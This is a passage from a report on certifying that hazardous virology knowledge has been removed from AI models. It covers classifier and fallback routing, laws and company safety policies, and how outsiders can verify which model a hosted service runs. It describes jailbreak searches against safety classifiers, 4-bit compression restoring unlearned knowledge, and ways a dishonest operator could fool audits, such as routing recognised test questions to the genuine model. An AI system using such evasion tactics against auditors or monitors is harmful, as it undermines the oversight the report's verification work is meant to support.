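
The middle column resembles Fable, where the main model is the stronger one and flagging more questions makes the service safer. The last column is a service that has had virology knowledge removed from its main model but not from its fallback. There the stricter classifier sends more questions to the fallback, and the user's chance of a correct answer rises from 32 to 56.5 per cent. The operator could avoid this by refusing flagged questions, which would make *b* zero, or by removing the same knowledge from the fallback. An operator who did neither could make the classifier stricter in good faith and end up giving out more of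 the removed knowledge.

### Telling removal from blocking

Suppose one service has a main model that knows virology very well, a classifier that catches every virology question, and a fallback model that never learned the subject. A second service has no classifier and runs only that fallback model. The same weights answer every virology question in both services, so no test made up of virology questions, however long, can distinguish them, even though the first service still holds the knowledge and the second doesn't.

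Real classifiers miss things, so outsiders can test the main model by looking for a jailbreak, a way of wording or structuring requests that gets past the safeguards. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic reports that an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) in over 1,000 hours, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. If a jailbreak produces a protocol, the main model either had it or could work it out, but finding nothing in 1,000 hours could mean either that the classifiers are very good or that the knowledge is gone. In Fable's case, we know from the existence of Mythos that the classifiers were the reason.

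A filter is easier to recognise when it also blocks harmless questions. A model that had lost only its knowledge of virology wouldn't need to hand over a question about how babies are made, so the June version of Fable would have looked like a model behind a filter even to someone who had never heard of Mythos. As the classifier gets better at blocking only the dangerous questions, the service looks more like one whose model doesn't know the answers.

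Researchers faced a version of this problem before commercial services did. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker et al., 2024) showed that simple prompting and filtering, which leave the weights unchanged, could do about as well on unlearning tests as methods that retrain the model, and called for measures that could distinguish the two. The more revealing tests since then, such as compressing the model or reading its activations, require the weights, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

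Outside testers also have trouble telling which model's answers they are scoring. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handed a task to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. Testers who used the API got refusals, which a scoring program could easily count as wrong answers. Anthropic's own results contain both effects. In the September comparison, Opus models completed most of the tasks on which Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened, and on one test of computer use Fable 5.1 scored zero on such tasks. A closed-book virology test run in the same way would have measured a mixture of what Opus 5 knows and how many questions the classifier caught.

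An auditor who wants to know about the weights therefore needs a version with the classifiers switched off. Only the developer can provide that, and developers sometimes do. For example, Help Net Security reports that the AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. However, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed any independent assessment of that version's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders a near-final model to review for several other risks. The review recommends an independent check, partly because Anthropic's own assessment relies largely on subjective evidence. Switching off the classifiers also wouldn't expose knowledge that the weights suppress, so the auditor would still need the tests for suppression.

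### What a new classifier can void

A classifier change can't make a true claim about the weights false. If the virology had been missing from Fable 5, it would have been missing on both 6 August and 8 August, however many more questions reached the model. The change could reveal that the claim had always been false, since Fable 5 would now answer questions that the old classifier had diverted. It could also undermine the evidence for the claim, because if an auditor had tested the weights through the public service with the classifiers running, some of the answers might have come from Opus.

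Claims about what users can obtain, however, may need to be rechecked when the served system changes. The August update sent many more biology questions to a stronger model, so it would have reopened any claim based on the old classifier's test results, even if the new classifier was just as good at stopping dangerous requests. A new fallback, a change in who gets approval, or a customer's decision to turn refusals into fallbacks would have the same effect.

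The sample configuration certificate has the opposite fault, because any change to the declared classifiers voids it, including an improvement. If the developer retrained a classifier to stop a newly found jailbreak, the certificate would end even though the service was safer. The developer would then have a reason to delay the repair, unless the certificate set out in advance which changes it allows and which tests the developer must repeat after making them.

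## What do current laws and company safety policies treat as the thing assessed?

Lawmakers and AI companies have already decided which changes to a model or service call for a new safety assessment. None of their rules deals specifically with removed knowledge, but a regulator could borrow from them when designing a certificate. Some also affect what a developer could gain by claiming that its model lacks dangerous knowledge.

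The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for AI systems, which include the software around a model. Developers of the most powerful models can meet their safety duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or they can comply another way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

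California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislators have also considered SB 813, which would let independent panels certify AI, and AB 1405, which would have AI auditors enrol with the state. Neither bill appears to be in force.

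METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. The table covers three of them, using OpenAI's policy as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

| Instrument | Thing assessed | What calls for a new assessment | Adding a tool | Changing a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The AI system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | If it has that effect | If it has that effect |
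| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The model, in all its versions | A change that undermines the case for accepting the risks | Yes, a named example | Only if it weakens that case |
| California SB 53 | The frontier model | A new or "substantially modified" model | Developer's criteria decide | Developer's criteria decide |
| New York RAISE Act | The frontier model | Closely follows SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
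| Illinois SB 315 | The frontier model and, in audits, the developer | As in SB 53, plus a yearly audit | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| California SB 813 (bill) | A model or an application | Left to the certifying panels | Left to the panels | Left to the panels |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | The auditor | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Each model, and all models together in periodic reports | A new model, or the next periodic report | Part of testing, not a stated trigger | Not a stated trigger |
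| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Models under SB 53 or the EU Code | Whatever those rules require | As in those rules | As in those rules |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A deployment, such as a model or an agent | A deployment that existing safeguards may not cover | Yes, if significant | If it makes earlier reports inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The model, tested with added tools | A new model, or a version with meaningful new abilities | Only through new abilities | A matter for the review of safeguards |

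### Systems under the EU AI Act

Under Recital 97, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, a weights file is not an AI system on its own. It becomes part of one when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission generally counts AI agents as systems because an agent usually has an interface as well as a model.

The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as sorting job applicants or marking exams. Before release, the provider must check that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think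 tank CERRE, analyses these two effects separately.

This rule avoids the fault in the sample configuration certificate, which ended even when a classifier improved. A company whose original assessment provided for regular retraining of its classifiers could presumably block a newly found jailbreak without a new assessment.

However, a general assistant doesn't become high-risk under the Act just because it can answer questions about virology, so the rule would not normally apply to the student who asked how laboratories rebuild a virus. The delayed high-risk duties also won't apply before December 2027.

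### What the Code counts as a model

The Act deals with weapons knowledge through its rules on models. The Code's safety chapter requires every company that signs to assess four risks, including help with chemical and biological attacks. The chapter formally applies to models, not systems, but its definition of a model includes much of the served system. One model can have many versions, including versions with different tools or safety measures. Fable and Mythos would be two versions of the same model, and the developer's assessment would have to consider both.

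Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how the released versions differ in their safeguards. The report also includes the system prompt and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include "access to additional tools", more computing power when the model answers, and new uses of the model inside other systems. Adding search or allowing longer reasoning can therefore require an update even though the weights stay the same.

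In the earlier example, search raised a never-trained model's score from an assumed 25 per cent to 60. If the developer had relied on the 25 per cent score to justify the release, it would have to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before offering search. Only deliberate changes to the model that reach the market require this work to be finished beforehand. After other developments, such as a serious incident, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and tools haven't changed.

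The examples don't include a changed classifier, but the list is open-ended. If the justification relied on a classifier, replacing it with one that missed more dangerous requests would weaken the justification. Elsewhere, the Code gives weakened safeguards as a reason to review the company's whole safety framework. An improved classifier would presumably require no update. The developer has to judge whether the new classifier is weaker or better, and a fall in fallbacks like the one Anthropic reported in August wouldn't be enough to tell.

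The Code's testing rules also require developers to give the model the kind of tools and computing power they expect it to have in use, and to match what misusers could get out of it. A closed-book score would therefore not be enough for a model that will have web search. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this attention to tool access as an advance on what companies did before. Some companies already vary their test conditions. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported some weapons-related results by whether the model succeeded in any of five attempts.

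The Code lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure, along with screening inputs and outputs and limiting who has access. It gives no special status to removing knowledge. The measures a developer picks must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A developer that published the weights would find this harder to show than one that kept them on its own servers.

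These rules have less force when another company adds the tool. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, that company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and connecting a search tool takes none. The original developer still has to consider integrations it knows about or could reasonably foresee. But if strangers download an unlearned model and attach their own tools, as in the situation Chen and colleagues tested, the developer may never learn which tools they chose.

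### A "substantially modified" model in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Before releasing a new one, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, the developer must publish a transparency report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

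The definitions in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) don't explain "substantially modified". The law has each large developer set out in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether a new search tool counts, and both might comply. Because the statute defines a frontier model by its training, a developer could argue that only more training substantially modifies it.

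SB 53 does not count information in a model's output toward catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the objection in O'Brien and colleagues' footnote that a person could run the same search without the model. A filtered model that searched the web and read out a page would probably create no catastrophic risk under the law, although it would give the user the removed knowledge.

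The exclusion is less clear when the model does more than repeat a page, which may be how it helped the novices in Zhang's study. If a model combines ten public papers into a procedure and corrects the user's mistakes, a court might find that no public source offers anything similar. A certificate that borrowed this exclusion would have to specify whether the exclusion covers only the facts or also the help in using them.

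SB 53 also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. A developer could well break the law by announcing that its model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon because it had removed the knowledge, if its own tests showed the knowledge returning under 4-bit compression. This could be a violation even if nobody had issued a certificate, and California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty. The law protects statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest developer who relied on a weak test might escape liability.

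### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois copied the basic structure of the California law, including a report for each new or substantially modified model. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also defines catastrophic risk by what happens in an incident "involving a frontier model", in nearly the same words as SB 53. The status of a new tool or classifier is therefore probably no clearer in Illinois than in California.

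Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York does, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

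The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Suppose a company's framework promised a closed-book biology test for every new model, and the company ran it each time. An auditor could accurately confirm that the company had kept its promise even if nobody had tested the service with search switched on. The audit is not evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, since it mainly concerns the developer's conduct.

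As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have left open whether a certificate covered a model or an application. The state's AB 1405 would set rules for auditors but would not settle what they should examine.

### Company thresholds and what removal could be worth

Company policies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Classifiers are usually one of those safeguards, but they don't lower the capability level that the company assigns to the model. For example, Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the same biological capabilities, although Fable's users can access fewer of them.

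If removing knowledge took a model below the threshold, its developer could argue that it needed no biology classifiers. This could make a claim of removal quite valuable, because classifiers cost money to run and annoy customers when they block harmless questions. The test would also matter more. If the developer used a closed-book test to show that the model was below the threshold, dropped the classifiers and later added search, users would get the reintroduced knowledge with no classifier to block it.

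Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable software and other aids during testing, so that the results also reflect systems people are likely to build with those models. The assessment is still of the model, but it covers some of the model's likely configurations.

Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to require a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Better prompting and tools could therefore contribute to a reassessment even if the company had trained nothing from scratch.

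By September 2026 Anthropic was describing a process in which it publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report covering all its models and safeguards together. The risk report appears regularly but not with every model, so a classifier change made between releases can be missing from both documents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes its models and actions as of 15 July, about three weeks before the company replaced Fable 5's biology classifier.

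In addition to its voluntary policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its obligations under rules such as SB 53 and the EU Code. A change that calls for an update under the Code should therefore also count under the framework. The same classifier change could lead to an update for European regulators without a new report under the voluntary policy.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to assessing the served system. Its 2025 version covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, which can include enabling fine-tuning or adding a major feature. A change counts if the company's earlier reports on the model's abilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply, so replacing a classifier could count too.

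### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High"

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and connect to services such as a user's email. OpenAI treated the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires strong safeguards before release. For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

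OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this definition, but chose the level as a precaution and turned on the associated safeguards. Its stated reason was uncertainty about how much help the agent might give, and it didn't attribute the decision to the weights alone or the tools alone.

The tools probably contributed, since browsing had already raised scores in OpenAI's earlier biology tests. But the model behind the agent was also new, and OpenAI had trained it to use those tools. A month earlier the company had warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, and in August it gave the same precautionary label to the reasoning version of GPT-5. It seems likely that OpenAI's models were approaching the threshold anyway and that the agent happened to launch first.

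ChatGPT agent is therefore a weak precedent for the claim that tools alone can push unchanged weights over a threshold. A stronger precedent would be an old model that OpenAI reclassified after adding only a browser. The case does show that a company can apply its strictest biology safeguards to a launch without first working out how much of the risk came from each part. An auditor certifying the weights would need to know that, though a regulator deciding whether to allow the launch might not.

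### Which version did the testers use?

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 promises that each section "states which configuration of the model it evaluated". Anthropic generally tests Mythos to learn what the weights can do, and Fable to learn what the public will experience. A certifier needs to know which one Anthropic tested, because a low biology score for Fable might come only from its classifiers.

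The card also shows how hard it is to keep such statements exact. Its summary of the catastrophic-risk tests states that all of them used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that several scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The company used it because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. That is sensible if the aim is to find the most the model can do, but the earlier version has different weights. Anyone issuing a weights certificate based on those scores would have to explain why they also apply to the released weights.

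Anthropic calls the earlier version representative. The experts who tried to use it for chemical and biological weapons planning generally had web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Their findings are useful evidence about what someone with a well-equipped model could do, but they can't show how much of the help came from the weights and how much from search. A certifier would want to know that if the developer claimed to have removed knowledge.

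The card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards, and in another as having more permissive safeguards than Fable, with only some relaxed for approved users. The version in the laboratory may differ from the one customers receive under the same name, and an auditor who read only the first description could mistake a test of one for a test of the other.

Settings and test software matter too. Anthropic updated its version of a virology test that includes images so that it could use newer models' reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, and all four scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221. But if a certificate had a pass mark of 0.57, the choice of test software would decide which model passed.

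System cards can also change after release. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company revised the June card when it changed a safeguard so that requests about developing advanced language models now go to an Opus model. It also removed or updated passages describing the earlier arrangement. A certifier who had cited the original card would need to keep a dated copy as a record of the safeguards running at launch.

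## Can an outsider confirm which system is being served?

Suppose the Example Assistant shows its users a certificate for the weights file with fingerprint 7c1e-a90f. The certificate helps them only if the service runs that file with the prompt, tools and classifiers the certificate declares. Anyone who downloads a model can check its file, but an outsider using a hosted service sees only the answers and has to rely on statistical tests or special hardware.

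### Fingerprints of published and hosted weights

A hash function calculates a file's fingerprint. With the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A developer who publishes certified weights can print the fingerprint on the certificate, and anyone who downloads the file can repeat the calculation and compare the two fingerprints. This takes no expertise in AI, and it works even if the file came from a stranger's website.

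A match shows that the two files are identical. A mismatch shows only that they differ, and not by how much.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that users of a hosted service can't access the weights or the machines that run them, so they can't hash the weights themselves. The company could publish a hash, but users would have to trust that it belongs to the model answering them.

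Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that several open models could name their family and developer but correctly reported their size or rounding less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt telling other models that they were Meta's Llama usually hid even the family name. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because an honest service would fail the check. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

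### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead check whether two sets of answers look like samples from the same source. The auditor sends a set of prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, with the same settings. Let y and y′ be two of the reference's answers to a prompt, and z and z′ two of the service's. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

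D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

averaged over the prompts. If the sources are the same, a reference answer resembles a service answer as much as it resembles another reference answer, and D is about zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 13, and one of each at 9. Then D is 12 + 13 − 18 = 7.

Chance alone will make D differ from zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a value to expect from identical models. The auditor can estimate this by mixing all the answers together, splitting them at random into two groups, and recalculating D, many times over. If the original D is larger than nearly all of these values, the auditor concludes that the service and the reference differ.

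Gao and colleagues simulated the test with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each source. It caught a typical altered model, such as one rounded to 4 bits or with a hidden watermark in its text, 77.4 per cent of the time. It detected a model rounded from 32 bits to 16 much less often.

They then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Since 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision, they flagged a service only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They flagged 11 of the 31, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Only two companies had disclosed any measure that could alter the answers. Answers from one company's version of a small Llama model differed from the reference about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model. Liang co-founded Together AI,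 one of the audited companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this, and the researchers published their code so that others can repeat the audit.

Llama suits this test because an auditor can download the weights and run a trusted reference, which no outsider can do for a model like Fable. A certifier could record the service's answers on the day it issues the certificate and compare later answers with them, but this would reveal only changes since that day.

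### Cheaper tests and continuous monitoring

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons cheap enough to run every hour. The method sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that some services return for each possible next token. It can detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, the researchers recorded 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company). No one confirmed the changes, and the two companies that replied to the researchers declined to give details. The method also works only on endpoints that return these probabilities, which were 23 per cent of those on a large marketplace.

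Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts where two candidates for the next word are almost exactly tied. With the temperature at its minimum, a small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two words stops appearing. They monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. According to a public changelog, one of these changes occurred because Together AI had redirected the name of an old Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

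A reseller that claims to offer another company's model is easier to audit, because its answers can be compared with those from the original developer's service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. With five such questions and 50 answers to each, the test clearly distinguished the claimed model from a substitute in nearly all of the 240 pairings. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost less than five cents.

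Miao and colleagues can also estimate how often a reseller uses a substitute. Suppose the claimed model picks the number 7 in 60 per cent of its answers, a known substitute picks it in 20 per cent, and the reseller's answers contain it 52 per cent of the time. If π is the share of requests that go to the substitute, then 0.6(1 − π) + 0.2π = 0.52, so π is 0.2. They suggest using the estimate to check a declared fallback during busy periods.

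The calculation assumes that routing doesn't depend on the question, but with Fable's classifiers it does. A test that asked only about numbers and colours would estimate π as zero even if the service sent every virology question to another model.

### Can a test tell a new system prompt from new weights?

Outside testing alone can't confirm which system is being served. Every test so far examines answers or the probabilities behind them, and a new system prompt can shift those just as new weights can. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a swapped model from added retrieval, tools or other changes to the service. They also found that changing the configuration could make the test reject a service that still ran the right model. The 2025 probability tracker has the same limitation.

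The meaning of a detected difference therefore depends on the certificate. A weights certificate may still be valid, since the operator may only have reworded a prompt. The sample configuration certificate ends if either the weights or the prompt changes, so a detected difference is a good reason to investigate. But if that certificate allowed some changes in advance, the auditor would have to ask the operator whether the change was one of them.

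An outsider may get a clue from which subjects the changed answers cover. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code and found that its answers to prompts from Wikipedia changed enough for the test to detect. Changes to weights seem to spread beyond the subject of the training, whereas an operator can confine a classifier to biology. If a service's answers changed only on virology, a new classifier or fallback would be a likelier explanation than new weights. This clue wouldn't distinguish new weights from a new general system prompt, which can also affect every subject.

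Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service, because the test covers only the prompts that the auditor tried. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a dishonest operator could recognise specially built test questions and send them to the genuine model, or substitute another model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a large Llama model's answers with answers from an 8-bit copy, the method of Gao and colleagues flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an unaltered model.

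### Services that changed while the name stayed the same

Most known changes don't involve a dishonest operator. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt on the social network X in three incidents. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues lists all three. Grok's weights would have had the same fingerprint throughout, so a weights certificate would have remained valid although users were getting a different service.

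Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse that year, and at the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin and colleagues (2026), citing Anthropic's own account, report that the faults went undetected for weeks. Anthropic knew its own weights and settings and still took weeks to notice the faults, which suggests that a certifier can't rely on the operator to notice every departure from a declared configuration.

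The clearest deliberate case is from June 2026, when Anthropic stated in the system card for Fable 5 that it would make the model less useful for building competing language models, and that users wouldn't see when this happened. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic planned to do this by rewriting prompts, adding fixed adjustments to the model's activations, or training a small set of extra weights. It expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The first two methods leave the weights file unchanged, but the extra weights would arguably have made a new model.

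Anthropic published the card on a Tuesday and dropped the plan late that Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as biology requests did at launch.

An outside test would probably have missed the limits. With 0.03 per cent of requests affected, an auditor who sent 250 ordinary requests would have had about a 7 per cent chance of getting at least one affected answer, and one answer wouldn't noticeably change the statistics. An auditor who asked only about building language models would have needed an unrestricted copy for comparison. People found out because Anthropic had disclosed the plan in its own document.

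Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one and learn to avoid it, so a visible one has to block more harmless requests. Publishing the full list of classifiers in a configuration certificate could help attackers in the same way. The operator could instead show the details only to the certifier and publish a fingerprint of them. Outsiders could then see that something had changed without learning what.

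Outsiders sometimes can't determine why a served model's behavior changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed in name and university. A year later, OpenAI still offered one of the models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, under the same name, and Facchini sent it 5,400 byte-identical requests. The model gave more money to founders from elite universities in both years, but the premium was about a fifth smaller in 2026. Facchini suggests that OpenAI changed something around the model, such as its filters or default settings, but can't confirm this. The 2025 data also lack a record of which model the service reported using, so the comparison depends on the name in the original code.

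Facchini couldn't check the other three models because the companies had retired two and withdrawn the third from the service used in the study. In October 2026, Google also began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and documented the switch. A certificate attached to a product name could thus end up describing a model that is no longer served under that name.

### Signed statements from the hardware

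Hardware can give outsiders better evidence than the system's answers can. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a shielded area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.

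In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that uses attestation to link a test result to the model that users reach.

1. The enclave starts from a published software image, and the chip signs a fingerprint of that image. The developer and the auditor check the signature.
2. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. Neither can see what the other sent.
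3. The enclave runs the test. The chip signs a statement that joins the fingerprints of the weights, program and questions to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. When the model later serves users, a new enclave loads the weights and compares their fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops.
5. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the weights and the test score.

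For knowledge removal, this would let an auditor keep a set of virology questions secret, so the developer couldn't train a model to fail them. Users could then confirm that the answers they receive came from the tested weights.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits, at fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a modern graphics chip. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 for the same kind of processor without an enclave and about 48 times the $0.12 for the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives the second ratio as 21.7, which matches the cost of the processor without an enclave relative to the graphics chip.

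Most of that overhead comes from running the model without a graphics chip. Some newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Cai and colleagues measured one with a similar Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the enclave reduced tokens per second by less than 3 per cent, though users waited 16 per cent longer for the first token. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, such enclaves couldn't span several graphics chips, and the largest models need more than one.

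Attestation also requires trusting the chip's maker. Researchers have broken some enclaves, for example by tampering with how the chip addresses memory, so a certifier would need a way to revoke attestations from chips with known flaws. A mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer would avoid relying on the chip, but Chauvin and colleagues (2025) note that one such proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

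The prototype can attest that one file is a compressed copy of another, so a developer can test the small copy and serve the large one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the small copy's score as a good approximation of the large one's. This may not hold for an unlearned model, because rounding the weights to 4 bits can bring back forgotten knowledge. A certifier should therefore test the model at the precision users will get.

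### What attestation could cover

Schnabl and colleagues fingerprinted weights, programs, test questions and individual exchanges. Fingerprinting would work for any file the enclave loads, so an operator could extend it to much of a declared configuration.

| Part of the served system | Could a fingerprint cover it? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at the precision served | Yes | Whether the knowledge is really gone |
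| System prompt and settings | Yes, if the enclave loads them | Text that users add |
| Classifiers, routing rules and fallback model | Yes, if they all run in enclaves | What the classifiers miss |
| A fixed document library | Yes | What the model can do with it |
| Rules about who gets access | The program, yes | Whether an approved person is who they claim to be |
| Live web search | The program that sends the query, but not the web | Which pages it will return tomorrow |

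If the list had included the system prompt, users could have seen at once that Grok's had changed. Attestation would have helped less with Anthropic's 2025 faults if the declared software itself contained the bug, because a fingerprint can confirm that a program is the declared one but not that it works.

The fingerprint doesn't cover anything outside the enclave. The prototype starts each session with empty memory and keeps nothing afterwards, which protects users' privacy. A service that remembers its users, or keeps records to catch someone asking the same question 300 times, would have to store that information elsewhere or give up some of this protection.

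Live web search is the hardest part to cover, because a fingerprint taken on the day of certification cannot cover a page posted the following week. An enclave could sign the search program, a list of permitted websites, and a copy of each page the model read before a particular answer. An auditor could later use those records to see where a protocol came from. An operator could instead search a frozen copy of the web, which can be fingerprinted, but the results would go out of date and each new copy would need a new fingerprint.

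## Which scope should the certificate have?

Attestation could confirm that a service runs everything its certificate lists, but a regulator still has to decide what goes on the list. The right scope depends on who will rely on the certificate. Someone who downloads a model needs a weights certificate, which covers the file itself. A regulator worried about a chatbot needs a service certificate, which covers what users can get from it. A configuration certificate falls between the two in scope and works only if the operator declares the configuration precisely.

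A certificate that makes a lasting claim about the weights and an expiring claim about the configuration looks like the best compromise. Nobody appears to have proposed such a certificate for removed knowledge, so this recommendation and the verdicts in the worked example below are this report's own judgements.

### The case for certifying the weights

When a developer publishes a model, only a claim about the weights applies to every copy. People who download the file choose their own system prompt and tools and can leave out the classifiers, so no operator can keep a promise about the service. The developer also can't take the file back, and O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a warning about this from the International AI Safety Report. In 2025 they estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones in ability. A weights certificate can be distributed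 with the file, and anyone can use a fingerprint to check that it matches their copy.

A true claim about the weights also stays true when the service is updated. Removal can help a hosted service too, because the knowledge will still be missing if a thief copies the weights or a user gets past the classifiers.

The weakness of a weights-only certificate is that readers may take it for a promise about the whole service. A company could truthfully advertise that an independent certifier had found none of the listed virology in its model. Users would reasonably assume that the company's assistant couldn't supply that virology, but an assistant with web search might. A disclaimer on the certificate would help, but advertisements could leave it out. The misreading could do harm if it persuaded the company or its regulator that the service needed no biology classifiers.

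Shumailov and colleagues ask who is responsible when someone supplies one harmless fact and the model combines it with others into a dangerous answer. They compare this to the old debate over whether to blame the person who carries out an act, the person who orders it, or the maker or designer of the tool. A developer can reasonably be held responsible for what its weights contain, but not for every document that another company's search tool finds.

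### Is safety a property of models?

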